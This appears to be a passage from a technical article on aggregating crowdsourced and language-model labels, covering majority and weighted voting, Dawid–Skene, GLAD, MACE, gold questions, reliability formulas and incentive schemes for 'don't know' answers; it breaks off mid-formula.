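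On multiple-choice questions, whether the correct answer gets the most votes depends partly on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose 34 of 100 people answer a GPQA question correctly. If the others divide evenly among the three wrong options, each gets 22 votes and the correct answer wins. If 50 people choose the same tempting wrong option, that option wins. Such options are plausible in specialist subjects. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of faulty reasoning, experts wrote wrong solutions to GPQA questions, intending the solutions to convince a non-expert even after a web search.

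An unclear image can cause the same labelling errors as a lack of expertise. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in photographs of the same underwater scenes at three levels of murkiness. The answer key came from the clear photographs. In moderately murky water, some volunteers outlined parts of one rock as separate objects, which didn't happen in clear water. In the murkiest water, volunteers missed many objects. A marine biologist might well miss them too, so a clearer picture would help more than a better-qualified labeller.

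### Experts disagree too

In the study of personality disorder diagnoses mentioned earlier, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of only 0.565. Agreement is often even lower when experts judge quality. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of manuscript reviewers, and an alpha of at most 0.22 among seven experts who rated arguments.

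The English teachers also had trouble rating consistently. Their alpha was 0.54 for the relevance of GPT-2's stories but below 0.2 for coherence. When Karpinska and colleagues asked two of them to rate the most disputed stories again, one contradicted their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases. Some disagreements came from gaps in general knowledge, and others from different views on whether slang counts as bad grammar. The teachers settled about 80% of the disagreements by discussing them, and the rest came from differences in how strict each teacher was.

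Experts dispute even some of GPQA's answers. The experts who worked on *FindTheFlaws*, most of whom had doctorates in relevant fields, disagreed with the question writers on seven questions. One of the original checkers had already expressed doubts about several of these.

Errors in an expert's labels can make non-experts look worse than they are. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of two-way choices, a non-expert is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Their labels will match on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items. If the expert's labels are the answer key, the non-expert will seem to be 74% accurate, and somebody who was always right would seem to be 90% accurate. If the expert and non-expert share a misconception, the non-expert can instead look better than they are, because their shared mistakes are marked correct.

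### Are language models better than crowd workers?

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared an early version of ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers. Both received the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by whether a text was about content moderation and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost about a thirtieth as much.

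"Accurate" here means matching the labels of political science students trained by the researchers. Gilardi and colleagues counted only texts on which two students had agreed. The students agreed on about 79% of texts on average, so the comparison left out many of the hardest ones. The result shows that ChatGPT came closer than the crowd workers to applying the researchers' categories as the students did. It doesn't show that ChatGPT could beat a well-run crowd project, because only two workers labelled each text, too few for a useful majority vote. ChatGPT was also often wrong, with accuracy ranging from 59% to 83% on the two-way question of whether a text was relevant.

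The study also found that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label for 91% to 97% of texts, while two crowd workers agreed on 56%. These figures measure different things, because running one model twice is more like asking one person the same question twice than like asking two people. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

Other early comparisons had similar results, though some were weaker. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task and matched them on two others.

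The restaurant study is a newer comparison that used an answer key made by experienced labellers. It compared the labels indirectly, by testing models trained on them. On the easier task, Gemma's labels were about as useful as the crowd's. On the harder task, Gemma's labels produced a better model than the crowd's with all four training methods, although the lead was under a point with the best-performing method. In one of the four, Gemma was also the model being tested, which may have given its own labels an advantage. On the harder task, Gemma agreed with itself far more often than the students agreed with each other (90.2% against 50.5%), yet the best model trained on Gemma's labels did worse than the best one trained on the students'.

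Models have also become better at specialist questions. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 got 39% of the Diamond questions right, scored against the question writers' answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that later models have done substantially better.

But models don't always cost less than people. Donhauser and colleagues paid crowd workers about 41 pence per sentence for labels from three people. They estimate that labelling a sentence costs at most a quarter of a US cent with a model like Gemma run on one's own hardware, but about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial model.

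## How does uneven skill make labels noisy, and how far can voting and weighting correct it?

Suppose a developer buys one label per item from a large pool of people, for a task with two possible answers. A fifth of the pool guess and are right half the time, and the rest are right 87.5% of the time. The labels are 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 80% correct. The guessers supply a fifth of the labels but cause half of the errors, and their errors are concentrated in their own batches. If everyone labels 100 items, a guesser's batch contains about 50 errors and anyone else's about 12.

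Average agreement can't reveal this. For two labellers with different skills *p*₁ and *p*₂, the earlier formula for agreement becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). When the developer draws both people at random from a large pool, the average of *p*₁*p*₂ is the square of the mean skill *μ*, so

average agreement = *μ*² + (1 − *μ*)²

With a mean skill of 0.80, pairs of labellers agree on 68% of items on average, whether everybody has a skill of 0.80 or a fifth of the pool are guessing. The developer can learn more from the agreement between particular pairs. In the pool with guessers, two of the better labellers agree on 78% of items, while any pair that includes a guesser agrees on 50%.

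### What does a majority vote add?

If three people with skill *p* label an item, the vote is right when all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At a skill of 0.7, that gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number of votes *m*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

C(*m*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *j*)

over every *j* greater than *m*/2, where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *m*. Five votes are right 0.837 of the time and eleven are right 0.922 of the time. The returns shrink quickly: the first two extra labels add 8.4 percentage points, and it takes six more labels to go from 0.837 to 0.922.

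The same formula works for a pool with uneven skill if a fresh random group labels each item, because each vote is then right with probability *μ*. The majority of three votes from the pool with the guessers is right 0.896 of the time, as if everyone had a skill of 0.80. Ding and Zhou (2016) analyse pools of this kind in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* and show that a vote doesn't converge on the correct label if the mean skill is 0.5 or less. Just above 0.5, voting works but needs many labels. In their bound, the number needed grows roughly with 1/(2*μ* − 1)², so a pool with a mean skill of 0.6 needs about nine times as many labels per item as one with 0.8.

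Knowing who the guessers are would help only slightly. If the developer could ignore their votes, three labels per item would give the right answer 0.914 of the time instead of 0.896. All of this gain comes from the 10% of items that go to two guessers and one better labeller. When an item has only one guesser, that person's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and ignoring it would leave the developer to toss a coin, which is no more accurate than the guess.

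### Items that most people get wrong

Skill also depends on the item. Suppose 80% of items are easy, so that everyone has a skill of 0.9 on them, and 20% are hard, with a skill of 0.4. People can do worse than guessing on a two-way choice if the wrong answer looks right, as with the tip to clean a bathroom with bleach and vinegar. One label per item is again right 80% of the time, but voting helps much less:

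| Source of the errors | Average agreement | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a skill of 0.80 on every item | 68% | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| A fifth of the pool guess | 68% | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| A fifth of the items are hard | 76% | 0.800 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.849 |

Extra votes push each item towards the answer that most of the pool would give. On easy items that answer is correct. On hard ones it is wrong, and the share of hard items with the wrong final label rises from 60% with one vote to 68% with five and 75% with eleven. Beyond five votes, the losses on hard items outweigh the gains on easy ones. With an unlimited number of votes, every easy item would be right and every hard one wrong, so accuracy would fall back to 0.80, the same as for a single label. (Adding labels only to disputed items would have the same problem,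 since hard items are the ones people dispute most.)

Labellers agree more often when the errors come from hard items than when they come from guessers, but voting corrects the errors from hard items less well. A developer who compared two such projects by their agreement would therefore wrongly expect voting to work better in the one with hard items.

### Weighting votes by skill

Three labellers, A, B and C, have skills of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. Their majority vote is right when at least two of them are right, which happens 91% of the time. A alone would be right 95% of the time, so the vote makes the labels worse. B and C correct A's mistakes on 2.6% of items but overrule A's correct answers on 6.7%.

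A vote weighted by accuracy can favour one skilled labeller over two less skilled ones. Suppose A, B and C are right 95%, 80% and 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. A calls a chatbot's answer "harmful", B and C call it "harmless", and the two labels are equally common. If "harmful" is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.0665. If "harmless" is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.026. "Harmful" is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be correct, even though only one of the three labellers chose it.

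Each labeller multiplies the odds in favour of their own answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

These log-odds weights are 2.94 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.62 for C. B and C together have a weight of 2.01, which is less than A's, so the weighted vote always follows A and is right 95% of the time. If the weights were equal to the skills, B and C could outvote A, because 0.80 and 0.65 add up to more than 0.95.

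B and C still affect how confident the developer can be. The label is about 99% likely to be correct when all three agree, and 72% likely when B and C both disagree with A. If a fourth labeller with a skill of 0.80 joined, B, C and the new labeller could overrule A by all voting against A, and accuracy would rise slightly, to 0.958.

Under this formula, a labeller who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time has a negative weight. A saboteur who would be right 80% of the time but reverses every answer has a skill of 0.20. Their votes are as useful as those of an honest labeller with a skill of 0.80, as long as the developer knows to flip them.

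If one label is rarer than the other, the developer should also add the logarithm of the rarer label's prior odds. When only 5% of answers are harmful, the odds of "harmful" start at 1 to 19, and a single "harmful" vote from A only makes them even.

### Estimating skill from the labels alone

Developers rarely know anyone's skill in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate it without gold labels. Suppose A, B and C label the same 400 items and their votes split as follows. (The counts are what their skills would produce on average.)

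| Votes | Items | Majority right, first estimate | Majority right, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 199 | 99% | 99% |
| C differs | 109 | 96% | 98% |
| B differs | 55 | 81% | 90% |
| A differs | 37 | 63% | 28% |

The method begins by treating the majority's answer as correct. The first estimates of skill are therefore 0.91 for A (363 of the 400 items), 0.86 for B and 0.73 for C. The estimates for B and C are too high and A's is too low, because when B and C make the same mistake, their answer counts as correct.

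The method next uses these skills to calculate the chance that the majority is right for each pattern of votes, as in the panel example. When A disagrees with the other two, that chance is 63%. The method then re-estimates each labeller's skill, counting each uncertain answer as a fraction of a correct one. A disagrees with the other two on 37 items and has a 37% chance of being right on each, which counts as 13.7 correct answers. Averaging the fractions over all 400 items gives new skills of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.68.

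The method repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. The chance that B and C are right and A is wrong drops from 63% to 55%, then 51%, then 49%, at which point A's answer becomes the final label for those 37 items. The skills settle at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65.

It may seem odd that anyone can work out who is right without knowing a single answer. The information comes from how agreement varies between pairs. A and B agree on 77% of items, A and C on 63.5%, and B and C on 59%, so A is the person with whom the others agree most. If mistakes are independent, then for any two labellers

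2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

The left side is 0.54 for A and B, 0.27 for A and C, and 0.18 for B and C. For A, (2*p* − 1)² = 0.54 × 0.27 / 0.18 = 0.81, so *p* is 0.95. The repeated steps give the same answer, and they also work for hundreds of labellers who each see only some of the items.

The full Dawid–Skene method gives each labeller a table of errors instead of a single skill score, which matters when people favour a particular label. Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, gives an example in which texts are labelled positive, negative or neutral. An expert calls a text positive, while a random clicker and a person who overuses "negative" both call it negative. The expert almost never labels a text positive when it isn't, and the person who overuses "negative" gives that label to half of positive texts. The method therefore puts the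 chance of "positive" at 93%, despite the majority vote for "negative".

### Difficult items and guessing

Dawid–Skene takes no account of how hard an item is. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each labeller an ability *θ* and each item an easiness *e*, which is always positive. The chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + exp(−*θe*))

A labeller with an ability of 1.5 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, 82% of the time at an easiness of 1, and 57% at 0.2. On very hard items, everyone's chance of being right approaches 50%, so disagreement on them is weak evidence of anyone's ability.

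In GLAD, the chance that a labeller with positive ability is right never falls below 50%. The model can describe items on which people have to guess, but not items that most people tend to get wrong, such as the hard items with a skill of 0.4. Other models allow for such items, but when labellers are equally skilled, a 60–40 split looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

MACE, introduced by Hovy and colleagues in 2013, is mainly a way to find labellers who don't try. It assumes that for each item a labeller either gives the correct answer or ignores the item and picks a label out of habit, for example by always clicking the first option. Somebody who tries on 75% of items and otherwise picks between two labels at random has a skill of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. MACE estimates how often each person tries, which is 75% in this example, and which labels they tend to pick when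 they don't.

GLAD has far fewer numbers to estimate than Dawid–Skene, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out, but it can't represent a labeller's tendency to confuse two particular labels. For a task with 22 categories, like NVIDIA's list of hazards, Dawid–Skene's full error table has 462 independent entries per labeller, too many to estimate from a worker who labels a few dozen items.

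### Gold questions

The more direct way to estimate skill is to mix in gold questions, which are items with gold labels. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 14, only 6% of the guessers in the first example would pass, and about 1% of the better labellers would fail. Removing those who failed would raise the accuracy of single labels from 80% to 87%.

Telling apart labellers with closer skill levels takes many more questions. A labeller with a skill of 0.80 could easily score from 12 to 19 out of 20, so the test can't reliably distinguish that person from one with a skill of 0.65. A hundred questions would narrow the range to about 72 to 88 out of 100, but many crowd workers never label that many items. In Snow and colleagues' 2008 sentence task, 164 people gave an average of 49 labels each, so even 20 gold questions per person would have added 40% to the work.

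Dawid–Skene uses every label a person gives, so it needs no extra labelling, but it estimates each person's skill by comparing their labels with the rest of the crowd's. Gold questions can reveal a mistake that the whole crowd makes, but only if they include the kind of item that causes it, and developers often choose gold questions because the answers are obvious. A labeller with a skill of 0.9 on easy items and 0.4 on hard ones would pass a test made of easy items.

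Developers can also combine Dawid–Skene with gold labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to merge labels from two language models, starting from 400 gold labels supplied by people. With only two labellers, such a starting point is nearly essential, because a single agreement rate can't determine two unknown skills. An agreement of 68% could mean that both labellers have a skill of 0.80, or that one has 0.95 and the other 0.70.

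### Do these methods beat a plain vote?

In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on six sets of crowd labels that also have trusted answers. The scores are F1 percentages, which in this study are close to the share of correct labels. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the labellers' accuracy, in percentage points.

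| Task | Labels per item | Spread | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 5.6 | 17 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Look-alike animals | 5.0 | 15 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 12 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
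| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

Weighting helped most where labellers differed most. In the music task, MACE gained ten points over a plain vote. The plain vote was less accurate there than the average labeller, probably because some of the weaker labellers did a lot of the labelling. On the two photograph tasks, where labellers had similar skill, weighting gained almost nothing.

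Dawid–Skene did best on the look-alike animals, where people tend to mistake one particular species for another. It did slightly worse than voting on CIFAR10N, where it had to estimate a ten-category error table from about 200 labels per person. Its gains on the sentence task were within the margin of error.

The number of labels per item seems to matter less than the spread in skill. Li (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, reported that most methods beat a majority vote only with three or fewer labels per item or with unreliable workers. In the newer comparison, the methods did no better than a majority vote on the photographs, which had three labels each, but gained two or three points on the film reviews, which had more than five. Six datasets are too few to settle the question, although the pattern is consistent with the fact that weighting can only help if labellers differ in skill.

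Weighting can also make labels less accurate when labellers' skill varies by type of item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs one case where weighting helps and one where it hurts. In the first, a few experts work among many people who click at random. Dawid–Skene identifies the experts and gives their labels more weight, while in a majority vote they are outnumbered. In the second, the experts are good at only one type of item, but Dawid–Skene gives them most of the weight on the other type too, and does worse than a majority vote.

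#### How sure are the final labels?

These methods also estimate how likely each label is to be correct, and the estimates can be far off. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) checked them on 39 crowd datasets in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. Majority voting is underconfident if the winning label's share of the votes is used as the confidence. For example, when five independent labellers, each with a skill of 0.80, split four to one, the winning label has 80% of the votes but a 98% chance of being correct.

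Dawid–Skene and GLAD were overconfident. On average, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 14 points, compared with 12 for a majority vote. Singer and colleagues reduced the gap to about 6 points for both methods by using items with known answers to adjust the confidence. A developer who plans to use the probabilities, and not just the labels, therefore needs some items with known answers, even with a method designed to work without them.

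### Few labels, shared mistakes and wrong majorities

Estimates of skill are unreliable for people who have labelled only a few items. Ding and Zhou consider it usually impossible to estimate an individual's skill in crowd work for this reason. A common fix is to pull uncertain estimates towards 0.5. Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012), in *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds*, use

(*a* + *K*) / (*c* + 2*K*)

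where *c* is the number of items a person has labelled, *a* is how often they matched the weighted majority, and *K* sets the strength of the pull. With *K* at 10, a newcomer who matched three times out of three scores 0.57, while somebody who matched 90 times out of 100 scores 0.83. Ertekin and colleagues wanted to predict the crowd's majority opinion cheaply, so agreement with the crowd was the right thing for them to measure. It is a weaker guide for a developer who wants the correct answer.

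Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because Dawid–Skene estimates skill from agreement. Suppose three labellers all have a skill of 0.80, but B and C get their answers by pasting each item into the same chatbot. They agree with each other on every item and with A on 68% of items. The method therefore estimates a skill of 1.00 for B and C and 0.68 for A. It then gives the chatbot's answer a probability of 1 on every item and is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for three independent labellers of the same skill.

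The effect also appears when language models do all the labelling. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had six models judge whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. Log-odds weights are the best possible only when mistakes are independent, so the study tested a method that also estimates which models tend to vote together and allows for it. Accuracy on the three tasks was:

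| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Allowing for shared votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Allowing for shared votes helped several times as much as weighting did. But six models form only 15 pairs, and every model can label every item. The 747 people who labelled CIFAR10N form 278,631 pairs, and most pairs had few or no items in common, so a crowd project couldn't estimate the relationship between each pair of labellers separately.

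No method that uses only the labels can correct for a crowd that is mostly wrong. In the calculation for A, 0.81 has two square roots, 0.9 and −0.9. The negative root gives skills of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 and reverses every final label, yet it fits the data equally well. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid such reversals by starting from the majority vote, which works as long as most labels are correct.

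A crowd that is right overall can still be wrong about one kind of item, and Dawid–Skene will then penalise the labellers who get those items right. Suppose a chemist who never makes a mistake joins a large crowd labelling the mix of easy and hard items. The majority is right on the easy 80% and wrong on the rest, so the chemist matches it 80% of the time. An ordinary labeller matches it on 90% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, or 84% overall. Dawid–Skene would therefore rate the chemist as the worst labeller in the crowd. Including gold questions about chemistry would correct this.

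### Mixing people and language models

Dawid–Skene can treat a language model as one more labeller with its own table of errors. But most recent work tests groups of models against people, and fewer studies combine the two in one pool.

*CrowdAgent* (2025) did combine them, by having language models, smaller models and people label in turn. People labelled the items on which the system's estimates were least certain. The system's score rose from 77.9 after the first round of language-model labels to 86.9 by the twelfth. This result supports the combination, but because models and people alternated, it doesn't isolate what the people contributed.

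Weighting by skill may leave crowd workers with little influence in a pool that also includes language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with the study's human coders more than crowd workers did, even though the researchers had blocked copying and pasting to stop workers from using chatbots. If the coders were right, the models were more accurate than the workers and would get most of the weight.

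The same study suggests that people and models find similar items hard. Two crowd workers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the texts where the models agreed least than on the texts where the models agreed most. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that people's mistakes are independent of models' mistakes, although this result doesn't prove that they make the same ones.

Mixing different models somewhat reduces shared mistakes. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of labelling harmful posts about US elections, a vote of three models generally matched the crowd's majority better than a single model did, particularly when the three came from different families. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) predicts that such mixing will have limited benefits.

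### Does averaging make ratings reliable?

For numerical ratings, developers usually take an average instead of a vote. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If one person's rating has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.40, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 2 / 2.6 = 0.77, and it takes six to reach 0.80. This is the earlier formula for the intraclass correlation in another form. If the variance between items is 40 and the variance between ratings of the same item is 60, one rating has a reliability of 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40, and the average of five has a reliability of 40 / (40 + 60 / 5) = 0.77.

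The reliability of the average of *k* ratings is called *k*-rater reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula is only approximate for votes. With two equally common labels and a skill of 0.7, the coefficient S from earlier is 0.16 between two individuals and 0.45 between the votes of two separate panels of five. The formula gives 0.49 for the panels.

In the formula, whatever raters agree on counts as a real difference between items. Suppose people who can't read the original language rate the accuracy of translations, and all give high marks to fluent mistranslations. Their shared error makes some items score higher than others, so it counts towards the 40. If it accounts for 15 of the 40 and is unrelated to true accuracy, only 25 / 52, or 48%, of the variation in the five-person averages reflects accuracy, although the reliability is 0.77. With more raters the reliability approaches 1, but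 the share that reflects accuracy can't rise above 25 / 40, or 63%.

Labels can become more reliable but less accurate. In the mix of easy and hard items, two separate panels of five would reach the same majority on 90% of items, and two panels of eleven would do so on 93%. But the larger panels' labels would be slightly less accurate, at 84.9% compared with 85.7%.

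## Does letting labellers answer "don't know" improve the labels?

Suppose a labeller is given 1,000 items that each have two possible labels, knows the correct label for 600 and has no idea about the rest. If the labeller has to answer every item, they will guess on the other 400 and get about 200 wrong, and the developer can't tell which labels are guesses. With a "don't know" button, the developer would get 600 correct labels and 400 blanks.

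In a plain vote, a guess counts as much as an informed answer. Suppose there are two possible labels, and one labeller knows the answer while two guess at random. Both guesses will be wrong a quarter of the time and outvote the correct label. If the two answer "don't know" instead, the correct label wins. Weighting labellers by skill doesn't fully solve this, because a weight reflects a labeller's average accuracy over many items and doesn't show which answers were guesses.

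Surveys of political knowledge suggest that people who say "don't know" usually don't know the answer. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* reports that such people did no better than chance when asked for their best guess. The option does lose some correct answers, since *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know". At that rate, the labeller with 600 known items would withhold 18 correct labels and about 200 wrong ones.

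### What can "don't know" mean?

A single "unsure" button hides the reason somebody pressed it, and different reasons call for different responses:

| Answer | What it tells the developer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | This labeller lacks the knowledge | Ask somebody else |
| "The item is unclear" | Other labellers will probably struggle too | Fix the guidelines or the item |
| "Both answers are equally good" | The labeller has judged the item | Keep it as a label |
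| "Skip" | Very little, since the reason could be boredom, distress or a page that didn't load | Ask for a reason |

In their interviews, Harvey and colleagues divided unclear items into two kinds. An ambiguous item has several correct labels because the instructions are incomplete, while an impossible item doesn't contain enough information to label. Better guidelines can resolve ambiguous items, such as an insult between friends that might be harassment, but not impossible ones, such as a blurred photograph.

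Recording "I don't know" as "equally good" can make a reward model less accurate, because a tie trains the model to give both answers the same score. If a labeller can't tell which of two chemistry answers is right and the developer stores that as a tie, training pushes the scores of the right and wrong answers closer together. Leaving the pair out would avoid this error.

*VeriTrail* (2025), a paper on finding unsupported claims in AI-written text, separated two kinds of "don't know" answer. Freelancers checking claims against a set of articles could choose "I Don't Understand the Claim" or report that the evidence conflicted with no clear resolution. Each answer made up only 1.6% of the labels, and the researchers excluded "I Don't Understand the Claim" from their analysis. Labellers agreed less on claims where somebody had expressed uncertainty, so even a rarely used option can help identify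 items that need another look.

### When is the option worth its cost?

A developer usually has to pay for a "don't know" too, since the labeller has spent time on the item. In their 2016 analysis, Ding and Zhou assume that declining costs as much as labelling, and compare how many people a developer must ask before a majority vote is reliable. Without the option, the leading term of the cost is the one from the earlier discussion of voting, with *μ* as the crowd's mean skill:

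1 / (2*μ* − 1)²

Now suppose that only people with a skill of at least *T* answer, and that they make up a share *η* of the crowd. The leading term becomes

1 / ((2*T* − 1)² *η*)

The part with *T* is smaller than before because the developer needs fewer votes from better labellers. Dividing by *η* accounts for the people who decline. If a quarter of the crowd answers, the developer has to ask four people to get one label.

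With *μ* = 0.6, the first term is 25. With *T* = 0.8 and *η* = 0.25, the second is 11, so the "don't know" option appears to cut the cost by more than half. If only 5% of the crowd reaches that skill, the second term is 56 and the option more than doubles the cost. The two terms are equal when one person in nine answers.

These terms leave out constants that matter here. Ding and Zhou's full formulas require about 170 people without the option and 189 with it to guarantee a 95% chance of a correct label, even when a quarter of the crowd qualifies. But these guarantees are conservative, and far fewer people would be enough. Direct calculation gives about 65 votes at a skill of 0.6 and seven at 0.8. Getting seven votes means asking 28 people if a quarter of them answer, or 140 if only 5% do. So the option can still more than halve the number of people needed, provided that enough of the crowd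 is skilled.

The larger problem is that the second term describes an ideal filter that sorts people by their true skill, whereas a "don't know" button sorts them by confidence. Ding and Zhou's guarantee for the button is weaker and depends on more confident labellers tending to be more skilled. It also requires labellers to pass a short unpaid test on gold questions first. If the confident quarter of the crowd is right only 70% of the time, the developer needs about 15 votes and has to ask 60 people to get them, hardly fewer than without the option.

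The analysis also assumes that there are two possible labels, that people report their confidence honestly, that the average labeller does better than chance, and that nobody's skill is more than 0.5 below the average. It treats every item as equally hard, so the "don't know" option can only separate better labellers from worse ones. The option is probably attractive mainly because the same person can be sure about one item and unsure about the next, which the analysis leaves out.

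Ding and Zhou tested the idea only on simulated labellers, with an average skill of 0.52. To imitate misplaced confidence, they treated labellers with very low skill the same as those with very high skill. Allowing "don't know" reduced the number of labellers needed for accurate votes, most of all when skill varied widely. For developers who don't know how skill varies in their crowd, they also proposed a method that tries different thresholds as the labels come in and gradually favours the ones that work best.

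### A test with real labellers

Zhong, Tang and Zhou, in *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option* (2015), again used simulation to compare labelling with and without an "unsure" option, this time in projects where an algorithm chooses which items to send to which labellers. Each of ten simulated labellers was right at least 90% of the time within an area of expertise. Outside that area, they answered little better than chance when they didn't have the option and always said "unsure" when they did. The option greatly reduced the number of wrong labels, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulated labellers always recognised when an item was outside their expertise.

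The study also had five people from the researchers' university sort 1,000 tweets into four topics, such as music or the British royal wedding of 2011, with the tweets' own hashtags as the answer key:

| Labeller | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 580 | 22 | 398 | 4% |
| Second | 732 | 33 | 235 | 4% |
| Third | 660 | 73 | 267 | 10% |
| Fourth | 425 | 89 | 486 | 17% |
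| Fifth | 741 | 47 | 212 | 6% |

The fourth labeller answered "unsure" most often and still made the most mistakes, so a developer can't assume that someone who often answers "unsure" labels the other items carefully. Nobody labelled the tweets without the "unsure" option, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the option prevented.

Zhong and colleagues showed that "unsure" answers are useful in themselves. They used these answers to learn which kinds of tweet each person could label, and sent later tweets to people likely to know the answer. The resulting classifier was more accurate than those from three methods that threw the "unsure" answers away. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suffer if labellers are falsely confident, because it relies on each person's own account of what they know.

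### Paying people to admit they don't know

The way labellers are paid can easily defeat the purpose of a "don't know" option. If declining pays nothing, labellers will guess. If it pays as much as a label, they can earn money by declining everything. At 10 cents an item, a labeller who presses "don't know" every two seconds earns $180 an hour.

Ding and Zhou suggest paying 1 for a label that matches the final vote, *T* for an "unsure", and nothing for a label that doesn't match. If *T* is 0.8, a labeller who is 90% sure of matching the vote expects to earn more by answering (0.9), while one who is 60% sure expects to earn more by choosing "unsure". But this scheme rewards agreement with the crowd rather than accuracy. A labeller trained in chemistry who knows that most others will get an item wrong would earn nothing for the correct answer.

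Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, use gold questions to set each labeller's bonus. In their example, the bonus starts at 10 cents and there are three gold questions. Each correct answer doubles the bonus, so three correct answers earn 80 cents. Each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer cancels it.

In the general rule, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*. If the current bonus is *B* and the labeller's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *pB*/*T* on average and declining is worth *B*. Answering therefore pays when *p* is greater than *T*. These are the average results of answering one gold question with 10 cents at stake:

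| Chance of being right | Bonus doubles (*T* = 0.5) | Bonus grows by a third (*T* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 cents | 6.7 cents |
| 60% | 12 cents | 8 cents |
| 75% | 15 cents | 10 cents |
| 90% | 18 cents | 12 cents |

A labeller who declines an item keeps the 10 cents. On a two-way item, a pure guess is also worth 10 cents on average, so doubling gives nobody a reason to decline. Doubling works better with four options, where a labeller may be only 30% sure of the best one. For two-way items, the developer needs a higher threshold, such as the 0.75 that Shah and Zhou used in their simulations.

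Shah and Zhou prove that their payment rule is the only one that rewards honest use of "don't know" and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. With three two-way gold questions and a threshold of 0.75, a random clicker averages only 3 cents, but someone who declines every question keeps the full 10 cents. The developer can't fix this by paying nothing to those who decline everything, because people who know none of the answers would then do better by guessing.

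The rule penalises honest mistakes heavily. A labeller who is right on 95% of the questions they answer has a 14% chance of losing the bonus if they answer three gold questions, and a 40% chance if they answer ten. Shah and Zhou reason that luck evens out over the many small tasks crowd workers do, so workers should care only about their average earnings.

Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, replace that assumption with a standard psychological model in which people dislike losses more than they like gains and misjudge probabilities. In this model, a labeller answers if

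*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*βT* / (1 − *T*))^(*δ*/*α*)

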